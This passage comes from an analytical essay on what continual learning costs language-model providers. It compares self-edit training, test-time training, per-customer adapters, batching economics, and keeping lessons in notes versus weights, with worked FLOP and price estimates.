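3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The system rewards the model for writing lists that led to better answers.

A model with 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training, and only 33.5% after training directly on the passage. Training with implications that the model wrote itself raised accuracy to 39.7%. After two rounds of practice at writing them, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly higher than with implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1 (46.3%). When the model learned 200 passages together, it scored 43.8%.

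The cheap versions of the formula may therefore underestimate the cost of learning. A developer could pay for a training pass over everything the model reads and find that it remembers almost nothing. Suppose instead that a model writes five tokens of implications for each source token and makes ten training passes over them with an adapter. Writing takes 10N operations and training takes 200N, so learning from one token takes 105 times as much compute as reading it. These numbers are only illustrative, but at that ratio, learning from 1% of what the model reads would roughly double its running costs, which is why the choice of what to learn matters so much.

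SEAL's practice rounds add computing time because the system has to train and test a new adapter to score each list, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage require 500 trials, or about four to six hours if they run one after another. The developer has to run these rounds only once, as long as the skill carries over to new material. It seems to carry over at least to learning many passages at once, but when the model learned passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

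The researchers also tested SEAL on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. The model chose how to vary the example puzzles and which training settings to use. After practice, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. Without weight updates, it solved none of the puzzles. This is weak evidence about puzzles in general, because the researchers tested only eight and picked ones they knew this kind of training could solve.

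### Updating parts of a model at different speeds

Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise between fixed weights and constant updates. It treats a network as a set of nested learning systems, each with its own update frequency. As IBM describes it, the parts that update most often handle the immediate context, slower parts learn more stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. Google's prototype, Hope, did better than a standard transformer and several other designs on tests of language modelling and common-sense reasoning.

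We can estimate how much compute learning adds in such a design by multiplying each part's share of the weights by the share of tokens it learns from, then adding the results. If 5% of the weights learn from every token, 15% learn from a tenth of them, and the rest stay fixed, the total is 6.5%. If the system reuses the forward pass, learning adds 4N × 6.5%, or 0.26N per token, which is 13% more than serving alone. The real figure would be higher if the error signal had to pass through fixed layers to reach the ones that learn.

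A slow update schedule reduces the arithmetic only if the updates leave out most of the tokens. If a part of the model changes once per million tokens but uses all million to work out the change, it needs as many backward passes as a part that changes constantly.

### Training a model on the one problem it is solving

All these methods use little compute on any one question. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which uses far more because it trains a model on a single problem to find one excellent solution.

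The model is gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. It makes 512 attempts at the problem, and a program scores each one, for example by timing a piece of code. The system uses the scores to update an adapter, giving most of the emphasis to the best attempts because only the best solution matters. It then starts the next 512 attempts from promising earlier solutions. After 50 rounds, or 25,600 attempts, it returns the best solution.

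With about 3,000 tokens of instructions and 16,000 tokens of output per attempt, a run costs around $500, or 2 cents per attempt. That bought the following results:

| Problem | Best human result | Best of 25,600 attempts with fixed weights | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
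| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Running time of a chip program on an H100, in microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder programming contest 58 (higher is better) | 847,674,723 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

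Most of these results were new records in January 2026. The exception in the table is the second autocorrelation inequality, where Google's AlphaEvolve had already reached 0.9610. TTT-Discover also matched the known records for packing circles into a square, but it did not beat the best human entries in a second chip-programming contest. A biologist who reviewed the single-cell result warned that a better benchmark score may not lead to new biological insights.

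On the chip program, the largest gain came from reusing earlier solutions, and updating the weights then cut the running time by another 42%. The team measured this by switching off one part of the system at a time. Independent attempts with fixed weights got the running time down to 5,352 microseconds. Building on earlier solutions, still with fixed weights, brought it to 2,061, and adding weight updates brought it to 1,203, which beat the best human. Weight updates without earlier solutions to build on only brought it to 5,274.

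The comparison with fixed weights also slightly favors learning. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave both methods the same number of attempts, but training on an attempt takes about twice as much arithmetic as generating it, even with an adapter. With the same computation, the fixed-weight model could have made around 75,000 attempts. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) makes this criticism. The extra attempts probably wouldn't change the result for the chip program, where attempts with fixed weights had stopped improving, but they might matter where the two methods had similar results.

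*Surprisal-Guided Selection* also tested how long such training should last. On coding tasks where most attempts receive an informative score, one or two updates worked best. In one run, the score peaked at 55.0% after the first update and then fell. Those experiments used 320 attempts, one-eightieth as many as TTT-Discover. The paper's explanation is that a long run helps only when informative scores are rare. That may be right, but the experiments also left out several features that keep TTT-Discover exploring, so a weaker training method could explain some of the decline.

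A full TTT-Discover run takes roughly 77,000 times as much arithmetic as a single attempt by a fixed-weight model. That is too expensive for an ordinary question, but cheap for finding a faster chip program that a company will run billions of times. A system that worked this way all the time would match the $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3's training run after about 11,000 such problems.

*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a cheaper variant that trains only a small model, which proposes high-level changes for a larger model to carry out. This removes most of the training cost, but the large model still has to generate the attempts, so the saving under the formula is at most about two thirds.

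### Why the bill is larger than the FLOP count

Training uses much more memory than serving because the backward pass needs intermediate results that a serving model can mostly discard. Developers who run short of memory can discard these results during training too and recalculate them later. If they repeat the whole forward pass, training takes 8N operations per token instead of 6N, and a model that trains once on every token it serves uses five times as much computation as one that only serves. Repeating the forward pass also cancels the computation saved by reusing the serving pass.

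Updating the weights also takes more memory per weight. A common way to train keeps four numbers for each one: the weight, the change computed from the latest data, and two running averages for the optimizer (the rule that sets the size of each update). At 4 bytes each, these take 16 bytes per weight, compared with 2 for serving. For a model with 671 billion parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, the total rises from 1.3 to 10.7 terabytes, or from about 17 chips with 80 gigabytes each to about 134. A sparse model needs this extra memory for every weight that might change, including those that are inactive for a given token.

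This is why full training usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model, according to Thinking Machines. So the chips that serve a model can't simply switch to full training when demand is low. Adapters avoid most of this problem because only the adapter needs the extra numbers, so a setup slightly larger than the one for serving is enough.

Small updates also use chips inefficiently. TTT-E2E could have learned more from each document by updating more often than every 1,000 tokens, but this used the chips so inefficiently that the researchers struggled to run experiments. SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds per trial. If a trial trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 tokens ten times over, the arithmetic takes only about a second at the speed DeepSeek's chips reached in training. Most of the time must go on other work, such as loading the model, starting the training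 and answering the test questions.

Updating the weights in the middle of a conversation can require extra computation. Models store intermediate results for earlier tokens so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. After an update, those stored results still come from the old weights. The system can either accept the mismatch or process the conversation again, which takes 2N FLOP per token.

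One effect works in the other direction. Because utilisation is often lower in serving than in training, a FLOP of learning can be cheaper than a FLOP of serving. In dollars, the formula becomes

cost compared with fixed weights = 1 + 3fk × (utilisation in serving ÷ utilisation in learning).

With 10% utilisation in serving and 25% in learning, as in the earlier comparison of training and use, learning once from everything multiplies the bill by 2.2 instead of 4. If small, scattered updates reduce utilisation in learning to 5%, the multiplier rises to 7. It will be closer to 2.2 for a company that saves up training data and trains on it in large batches, and closer to 7 for a model that has to learn in the middle of a task.

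### Is $20 to $100 a month realistic?

One of the few price estimates for a chatbot that learns about its user comes from a dinner party that Liu (2025) recalls in *Dwarkesh Patel dinner party*. A guest who had drafted an essay on the question estimated an extra $20 to $100 a month. The others at the table tried to reproduce the estimate, starting from a $20 subscription. One multiplied by three to cover the backward pass. Another said multiplying by two would be enough if only the later half of the layers were trained, since that would halve the backward pass.

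Both shortcuts agree with the formula if the model learns once from everything and reuses the forward pass. The extra cost is then $40 a month with one shortcut and $20 with the other. With a separate forward pass, full training adds $60 a month. Raising that to $100 would require an fk of about 1.7, which means going over much of the material twice.

The weak point is that $20 is the subscription price, not the cost of the computing. DeepSeek's chip rental came to about 15% of what its traffic would have earned at list prices. At that ratio, a $20 subscriber uses about $3 of computing a month, and learning once from everything would add only about $9.

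But SEAL's results suggest that a single pass over someone's conversations would teach the model very little. Rewriting the conversations and making repeated passes over them would cost 105 times as much as reading them. At that rate, learning from everything would add more than $300 a month, while learning from the most useful 1% would add about $3. The dinner-party range is therefore plausible, but the price depends far more on how much of the conversations the model learns from than on the factors of two and three that the guests discussed. These figures exclude the cost of storing and running separate weights for each subscriber.

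## Serving models whose weights differ between customers

AI providers keep inference cheap by running one set of weights for thousands of people at once. If every customer has different weights, providers lose most of that saving unless they can store the differences separately from the rest of the model.

### How a batch shares the weights

A chip stores a model's weights in memory and has to move them to its processors to use them. To generate one token, it moves every weight the token uses and does one multiply-and-add with each. Moving a weight takes far longer than using it, so a chip that generates text for one user at a time spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

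In a batch, the chip reads each weight once and uses it for many sequences (conversations or tasks in progress). In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, an episode from April 2026, Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, works out how large a batch has to be before memory stops being the limit. Let:

- b be the number of sequences in the batch;
- N be the model's active parameters and P its total parameters;
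- A be the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second;
- M be the number of weights it can read per second.

Writing one token for every sequence takes bN ÷ A seconds of arithmetic. In a large batch, different tokens use different parts of a sparse model, so the chip reads nearly all the weights, which takes P ÷ M seconds. The chip reads and calculates at the same time, so the slower process sets the pace. They take equally long when

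b = (A ÷ M) × (P ÷ N).

Adding sequences to a smaller batch makes each token much cheaper because the processors would otherwise be waiting for data from memory, but in a larger batch arithmetic is the limit, and adding more sequences saves little per token.

A ÷ M depends only on the chip. Each second, an H800 can do about 990 trillion multiply-and-add steps with 8-bit numbers and read about 3.35 trillion 8-bit weights, a ratio of roughly 300. Pope says the ratio is close to 300 for most GPUs and has stayed fairly stable across generations. But according to *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), it is eight times lower on Nvidia's H20, which has much less arithmetic power than an H100.

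P ÷ N depends only on the model. It is 1 for a model that uses all its weights on every token, so a batch of 300 is enough. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them on each token, so its ratio is about 18 and it needs a batch of about 5,400.

Patel's August 2026 predictions put the efficient batch for DeepSeek-V3 above 2,400. That number comes from Pope, who assumed that the model uses 32 of its 256 experts (the blocks a sparse model chooses between) for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the number as 8. The ratio of total to active parameters is 18, rather than 32 (256 divided by 8), because some parts of the network, such as attention, process every token. Patel's "above 2,400" is therefore correct, but 2,400 is less than half the figure the formula gives.

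Pope adds that companies usually run batches two or three times larger than the formula suggests, because real chips fall short of their theoretical speeds. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025, when each server of eight chips generated about 14,800 tokens a second and each user received 20 to 22. According to Analytics Vidhya, DeepSeek generated text on groups of 18 servers. Each group must therefore have handled about 12,700 sequences at once, 2.3 times the 5,400 that the formula suggests.

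Few customers could fill such a batch. At 21 tokens a second each, 5,400 sequences produce nearly 10 billion tokens a day. DeepSeek's users received 168 billion that day, enough to fill 17 such batches. If DeepSeek had split that traffic equally among 20 customers, each with its own full set of weights, none of them would have filled an efficient batch.

### What it costs to serve one customer alone

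With one sequence, the chip reads only the 37 billion weights that the token uses. It does one calculation with each weight in the time it could have done 300, so a token costs about 300 times as much as in a full batch. As the batch grows, its tokens use more of the experts, so the number of weights the chip has to read rises from 37 billion towards 671 billion. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that sparse models therefore need many more users to get the same savings.

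The 300-fold penalty leaves out the memory reads for each conversation. For each new token, the chip also has to read the stored results for the earlier tokens in that sequence, which other sequences can't share. A model like DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, according to *Think Before You Grid-Search*. DeepSeek's average context was about 5,000 tokens, so the chip would read about 0.35 gigabytes for every new token. A full batch needs these reads for every sequence too, so the penalty for serving one customer alone is less than 300-fold.

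The table gives the minimum cost per token for DeepSeek-V3, relative to the cost at a batch size of 5,400. It assumes one byte per weight and random routing of tokens to experts.

| Sequences in the batch | Weights read at each step | Relative cost, very short contexts | Relative cost, 5,000-token contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 GB | 300 | 79 |
| 10 | 195 GB | 158 | 42 |
| 100 | 643 GB | 52 | 14 |
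| 1,000 | 671 GB | 5 | 2 |
| 5,400 | 671 GB | 1 | 1 |

Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that serving a user alone might carry a penalty of 100 times or more, which fits these estimates. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that eight of its Blackwell chips running DeepSeek-R1 could write over 250 tokens a second for each user, or over 30,000 in total. If the first number comes from serving one user at a time, the penalty is about 120 times, which also fits Patel's estimate.

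Ordinary software can make serving a single user even slower than the hardware requires. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) tested GLM-5, a sparse model with 744 billion parameters. Eight B200 chips should be able to generate about 1,500 tokens a second for one user, based on their memory speed and the 42 gigabytes of weights used for each token. TileRT, an engine built to serve one request at a time, reached 494. The best conventional engine at the same precision reached only 136, because the chips lose time starting and stopping thousands of small programs.

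The penalty is much smaller for reading input than for writing output. When a user pastes in a long document, the chip can process its tokens together, so a single request can keep the chip busy. In DeepSeek's figures, writing took about 58% of the chips' time. For a customer with the same mix of reading and writing, a 100-fold penalty on writing alone would multiply the total bill by about 58.

Small batches also give faster answers, and some customers pay for speed. Patel mentioned coding assistants that charge six times the normal price to write 2.5 times as fast. According to SemiAnalysis, a million tokens from DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's B300 chips cost 11 cents when each user gets 50 tokens a second and 96 cents when each gets 198. For a customer who wanted fast answers anyway, private weights would add less to the price than the table suggests.

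The minimum bill may matter more to a company than efficiency. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 fits on nine 80-gigabyte chips, with room for about 140 sequences of average length. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost about $158,000 a year, however little anyone uses them. For a company with 1,000 employees, that is $158 per employee per year, which many companies would accept for a model that had learned their business, even if most of the chips' arithmetic capacity went unused. The full $158,000 would be too expensive for one person.

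Patel is right that full private weights favour large organisations, but an organisation needs perhaps only a few hundred employees to afford the fixed cost. To match the provider's efficiency, it needs thousands of simultaneous sequences.

### Sharing a base and adding adapters

Pooled learning avoids the problem, since everyone uses the same weights and the batches stay full. But customers may not want to put what they know into a model that their competitors also use. Adapters keep what the model learns from each customer separate, while customers still share most of the weights.

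If x is the list of numbers entering a layer, W the layer's large weight matrix, and A and B the adapter's two thin matrices, the layer's output is

x(W + AB) = xW + xAB.

A provider with one customer can add AB to W in advance, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original. But no other customer can use the combined weights. If the provider keeps AB separate from W, the chip can read W once to calculate xW for the whole batch, then calculate xAB for each customer and add the two results.

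The remaining difficulty is that each customer has a different A and B, which the chip can't fold into the one large multiplication that handles W, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains. Early systems ran a separate small program for each request, which left the chip idle much of the time. Two systems from 2023 fixed most of this, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025). Punica gathered the small multiplications for many adapters into one operation. S-LoRA kept most adapters in the server's ordinary memory and copied them to the chip when a request needed them, which let it offer thousands of adapters from one machine, as *S-LoRA* (2023) reports. *LoRA Land* (2024) described a public website that served 25 customised versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from a single A100 chip.

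Those were small models by today's standards, and adapters take up more room on sparse ones. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, compared adapters of rank 64 on several models:

| Model | Size of the model | Size of one adapter | Adapters per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 474 |
| Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (sparse, 8 experts) | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 59 |
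| Qwen3 30B (sparse, 128 experts) | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 |

The Qwen model is less than half the size of the larger Llama, but its adapter is six times as big because each of its experts has its own A and B matrices.

By the same calculation, an adapter of rank 16 on every expert in DeepSeek-V3 has about 6.6 billion weights and takes 13 gigabytes at two bytes each. In a test on a sparse model, Thinking Machines divided the rank by the number of active experts. The same division for DeepSeek-V3 gives rank 2 on each expert and a total of about 1.6 gigabytes.

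Each token passes through only a few experts, so the chip reads only a small part of the adapter per token, 0.46 gigabytes with the large design or 0.06 gigabytes with the small one. In a full batch with average contexts, the chip already reads about 0.47 gigabytes per token without an adapter. A personal adapter adds between 12% and 100% to this memory traffic, while full private weights would multiply the cost of a lone user's tokens by 79.

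Storage is the tighter limit. One of DeepSeek's groups of 18 servers has 11.5 terabytes of chip memory. The model and 12,700 conversations leave at most about 6.4 terabytes free, enough for about 3,900 of the small adapters or 480 of the large ones. If each conversation came from a different customer, most of their adapters wouldn't fit.

Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters for Mixtral on eight chips and varied how many the chips could hold at once. When only a small share fitted, the slowest 5% of requests waited hundreds of seconds for their first token, against a target of a quarter of a second. Requests whose adapters weren't loaded couldn't join a batch, so the batches also shrank. Their system, InfiniLoRA, moves the adapters to separate chips and calculates xAB there while the main chips calculate xW. On average, it handled about three times as many requests as existing systems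 within the same time limits.

Even when all the adapters fit, the chips slow down as the number of different adapters in a batch grows. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran batches of 256 requests on two small models. The Mistral model took 36 milliseconds to write one token for every request when the batch used 8 different adapters, and 80 milliseconds when it used 128. The Llama model slowed by a similar factor, from 22 to 49 milliseconds.

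Some of that slowdown is avoidable, because the standard software reserves enough work slots for each adapter to handle all 256 requests, even if only two use it. Matching the slots to the requests cut the time spent on adapters by 28%. The team also switched adapters off partway through an answer and let the base model finish. Together, the changes let the system complete up to three times as many requests, with accuracy 1.8 percentage points lower on average.

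Switching off adapters early may work less well for continual learning. On a set of medical questions, the Llama model could skip 92% of the adapter's work and lose less than one point, but switching it off early lowered scores more in mathematics and science. An adapter that contains a customer's own facts might be needed until the end of the answer.

These measurements support the reply to Patel. Adapters roughly double the cost of serving many different customers, and better software is reducing that overhead. Full private weights cost a lone user about a hundred times as much. Patel allowed for this by limiting the argument to companies whose knowledge needs full weight updates and won't fit in an adapter.

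### How much an adapter can hold

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured storage directly by training adapters to memorise random strings of tokens, which a model can predict only by remembering them. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight, compared with 3.95 when the researchers trained the whole model. This supports the estimate of 2 bits per weight that Thinking Machines used. A rank-16 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has about 44 million weights, so it could hold 11 to 19 megabytes.

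How much an adapter can store also depends on which layers it is attached to. In one small Qwen model, adapters on the MLP layers stored more than four times as much as similarly sized adapters on the attention layers.

In practice, an adapter can fail to learn new facts long before it is full. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-32 adapter on an invented phone book of 64,000 tokens, and the adapter couldn't learn all of it. A phone book of that length contains a few thousand numbers, or roughly 100,000 bits. By the 2-bit rule, the adapter had room for more than a thousand times as much. It probably needed more training. Back and colleagues made 1,500 updates with 8 examples each, while Tan and colleagues made up to 256,000 updates with 512 examples each on their smallest models. Filling an adapter seems possible but expensive because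 of the extra passes over the data, which the cost formula counts in k.

Splitting the phone book among eight small adapters, with the same total number of weights, kept accuracy high, but this assumed the system always picked the right adapter for each question. When Back and colleagues tried the idea on research papers and chose adapters by text similarity, performance fell sharply, sometimes below that of a single adapter trained on everything. Better training data helped more reliably. On questions about the papers, Llama scored 3.2 out of 10 after training on the original text, 5.9 after training on questions and answers written from it, and 6.8 after training on a mixture of formats.

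Studies of ordinary text disagree about whether adapters keep up with full training:

- *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment on Llama-2-7B in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 learned less than full training did. Rank 256 closed the gap for learning to follow instructions, but not for continued training on large amounts of text.
- Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages newer than the models' original data. An adapter of sufficient rank matched full training.
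- Baseten, which hosts AI models for other companies, trained adapters to write up clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up with full training.
- Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, write that adapters often do worse in continual learning. They found that high-rank adapters tend to use only a small part of their rank, and that a change to the training objective helped.

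The result from Öncel and colleagues comes closest to what a continually learning model would do, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Full training raised the models' scores on recent news by only about 4 points out of 100 on average, so the adapters had little to match. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) also found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, even when their scores are equal.

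The case for adapters is stronger in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt provides about 1 bit of information, so the model learned at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result, which would mean a large improvement in reasoning fits in a small file.

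But reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model a customer's facts. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in the training data and trained the same adapter in two ways. Training on the written answers stored 92% of the secret information. Reinforcement learning stored none of it, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so was almost never rewarded for one. The bakery's bookkeeper could get better at checking invoices through practice, but it would have to learn the flour supplier's account number from text. The result also points to a risk in pooled learning, since a model trained on customers' text may store secrets that other customers could extract.

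### Which customers would outgrow an adapter

The customers with the most data for a model to learn from are usually also the ones with the most traffic. If one person's AI agent wrote 21 tokens a second without stopping, it would produce about 660 million tokens a year. If the model learned from a tenth of them, it would take about 21 years to fill the largest adapter that Thinking Machines lists, which has room for about 1.4 billion tokens. A company running 5,400 such agents would fill it in less than two days, but it would also have enough traffic to serve its own full set of weights efficiently.

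On these numbers, small customers would lose little by using adapters, and large organisations would have a much smaller advantage than Patel expects. An adapter would need to store even less than estimated, because much of what an agent writes repeats information already in the model's weights.

The conclusion changes if adapters in real use store only a thousandth of what they could, as in the phone-book experiment. One person's agent would then fill the adapter in about eight days. That person would have to pay for much longer training, accept that the model forgets, or keep most of the knowledge outside the weights. A large company could instead train a full private model. Researchers have tested adapters on fixed sets of facts and on a few billion tokens of web text, but a customer's adapter would have to absorb new lessons for years.

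Model design could also widen the gap. Pope argues that developers with enough users should keep making their models sparser, since a larger batch can spread the cost of reading more weights over more requests. The sparser the model, the more traffic a customer needs to run private weights efficiently. If developers add experts to increase sparsity, adapters also get larger, so pooled learning becomes cheaper relative to both private weights and adapters.

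## Deciding whether to store what was learned in the weights or outside them

A system can also learn without changing its weights, by writing down lessons that the model reads when it needs them. All customers then share one set of weights, which keeps batches full and avoids the cost of updates. But running the model costs more, because it has to process the lessons again each time it uses them.

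### Ways to keep lessons outside the weights

The simplest method is to leave everything in the context window. Epoch AI calculated that if an agent records its work as two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each, a window of 1 million tokens would hold about half an hour, and 10 billion tokens would hold eight months. Text takes far fewer tokens. An office worker might read and think about 100,000 tokens' worth of text a day, or about 35 million a year.

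When Epoch made these estimates, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a window of 1 million tokens and context lengths had been growing thirtyfold a year. Commercial models' windows have grown more slowly since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1.05 million tokens. Cost is one obstacle. According to Epoch, Google held back a 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was so expensive to run.

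A long context keeps adding to the cost of running a model after the first reading, because the chip reads the stored results for all of it whenever it writes a token. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, 500,000 tokens of lessons take up 35 gigabytes. One of DeepSeek's groups of 18 servers would have room for about 300 such conversations instead of 12,700, unless conversations that used the same lessons shared a stored copy. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 8B's peak output on a single H100 chip fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

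Notes take up less room. The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a model that finishes each task by writing a few short memories, such as which language a company prefers, and some longer documentation. The memories stay in the context window permanently, while the documentation is stored on disk for the model to look up. Suppose the window holds 1 million tokens, a task needs half of it, and each task adds 1,000 tokens of memories. At ten tasks a day, the memories fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a new model, which can compress the old memories and continue. The post describes this scenario as close to a worst case. At 1,000 tokens of memories a day, the space would last more than a year.

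A retrieval system searches a large store and puts only the relevant passages in the model's context window. The model processes less text, but the search also takes computation. In *Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era* (2026), a model first organises each document into a tree. For every question, it then scores the passages for relevance and makes three more requests to decide how many to include. A cheap model can do this, so the method saves money if the model that answers the question is expensive enough.

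Some systems do part of the work before they receive a question. In *Librarian Agents* (2026), a model first prepares a workspace from a collection of documents. If preparation takes B tokens, each answer takes A tokens, and people ask q questions, the average is B/q + A tokens per question. At ten questions per collection, a model trained for this job used 34% fewer tokens per correct answer than one without that training. It used more tokens per question, but more of its answers were right.

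### When training becomes cheaper than rereading

Suppose a lesson is L tokens long. Training on it k times takes 6NkL FLOP, and reading it takes 2NL. With prompt caching, the provider saves the intermediate results of one reading and loads them for the next, so each use costs only a fraction c of the price of fresh text. After n uses, rereading has cost 2NLcn. That equals the cost of training when

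2NLcn = 6NkL, which gives n = 3k/c.

The number of uses needed before training becomes cheaper than rereading the lesson doesn't depend on the lesson's length or the model's size. With ten training passes, it is 30 if the model reads the lesson afresh each time, and 300 if cached reading costs a tenth as much.

Cached input cost a tenth as much as fresh input in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* documentation in October 2025. OpenAI still uses that ratio for GPT-6 Astra, charging $10 per million tokens for fresh input and $1 for cached input. Anthropic cut its price for rereading cached text by 75% in September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page now lists $8 for fresh input and 20 cents for cached input, or a fortieth as much. In May 2026, DeepSeek's price for cached input on V4-Pro was 1/120 of its price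 for fresh input.

The table gives the number of uses after which training takes less total compute. An adapter reduces the compute for a training pass from 6N to about 4N per token. The last column uses the earlier SEAL-based example, in which a model rewrites the text before training on it and learning takes 105 times as much compute as reading.

| How the model rereads the lesson | c | Ten passes, all weights | Ten passes, adapter | Rewriting first, adapter |
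|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh each time | 1 | 30 | 20 | 105 |
| Cached, GPT-6 Astra | 1/10 | 300 | 200 | 1,050 |
| Cached, Claude Fable 5.2 | 1/40 | 1,200 | 800 | 4,200 |
| Cached, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1/120 | 3,600 | 2,400 | 12,600 |

A single customer's small lessons are usually better left as notes, while lessons pooled across many customers easily pass the break-even point for training. The baker's correction about the flour supplier fits in a note of 100 tokens. At Fable 5.2's price for fresh input, reading it twice a day costs about 58 cents a year, far less than training and testing a model. But if a million businesses used a 100-token tip about duplicate invoices just as often, reading it would cost $580,000 a year, and one round of training could put it into the weights they all share.

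The choice is harder for a large private notebook, because an agent might call the model 100 times during a task and each call has to include the notes. Reading 500,000 tokens of cached notes costs 10 cents per call, or $100 a day for an agent that does ten tasks a day. If a FLOP of training costs the same as a FLOP of reading, training on the notebook for ten passes costs about $120, and the method that rewrites the text first costs about $420. Training would pay for itself in about one to four days.

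Retrieval makes the notes more competitive with training. If a search picks out the 5,000 most relevant tokens, each call costs 4 cents even without caching, and training takes three to eleven days to pay off. Caching within a task would lengthen that period, while the cost of the search would shorten it somewhat.

### What the formula leaves out

Under its 2025 rules, Anthropic kept saved results for only five minutes or an hour, and charged 1.25 or 2 times the ordinary reading price to save them. With the five-minute option, one write and nine reads cost an average of 0.215 times the fresh price, so the break-even point falls from 300 uses to 140. A lesson that comes up once a day gets no discount, and neither do very short prompts. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) gives minimum lengths of 1,024 tokens for OpenAI and Anthropic and 4,096 for Google.

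Long notes also cost more than the formula implies, because the 2N rule leaves out most of the compute used for attention. OpenAI's prices reflect some of this cost. GPT-6 Astra's input and cache prices double when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, so training pays off after half as many uses.

Other costs favour storing lessons in notes. A new model can use its predecessor's notes on its first day, but a developer has to train it again on any lessons stored in private weights. If new models arrive every 50 days, a lesson that needs 1,200 uses to recover its training cost has to come up 24 times a day. Private weights or adapters also make serving more expensive. Notes are easier to correct, since a person can fix a wrong one with a text editor.

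The formula's biggest assumption is that a model uses a lesson equally well whether it has read it or trained on it.

### What happens when tasks and facts change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, published in July 2026 by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, tested this assumption in several settings. The researchers gave a model a series of stages in a fixed order, let each method make its updates after each stage, and then tested the model on that stage and on earlier and later ones. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its reasoning mode switched off.

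| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The instructions, which a model rewrites and tests |
| ACE | A playbook of tips, which a model edits after each batch of work |
| SFT | All weights, by training on correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights, while keeping the model close to its own earlier predictions |
| GRPO | All weights, by reinforcement learning on whether answers are correct |
| SDPO | All weights, by training the model to prefer its better answers to its worse ones |
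| Cartridges | A small trained cache, with the weights fixed |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, which reset after each input |

In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the instructions for biology. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the original model's score on all three tasks. Scores for the two compression methods, Cartridges and In-place TTT, mostly stayed flat or fell.

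GEPA failed partly because of the setup. It carried one set of instructions from stage to stage, and nothing rewarded keeping the finance advice while it optimised for biology. A system that saved separate instructions for each subject and looked up the right ones would have avoided the problem, but the experiments didn't include retrieval.

Facts that change were harder for every method. The team compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, then tested the model on facts that had changed and facts that hadn't, scoring it from 0 to 1. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. These drops looked like strong evidence that learning new facts damages old ones.

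Most of the damage disappeared when the team cleaned the data. Many of the "changes" had been reformatting or reordered lists, and the original scoring gave no credit for nearly correct answers. On the cleaned data, SDFT didn't harm unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the new ones. Only SDPO and GRPO clearly beat the untrained model on changed facts, scoring about 0.22 in the last stage against 0.17, which is still poor for any product. For facts that change every month, looking up the current article seems better than any of the eight methods.

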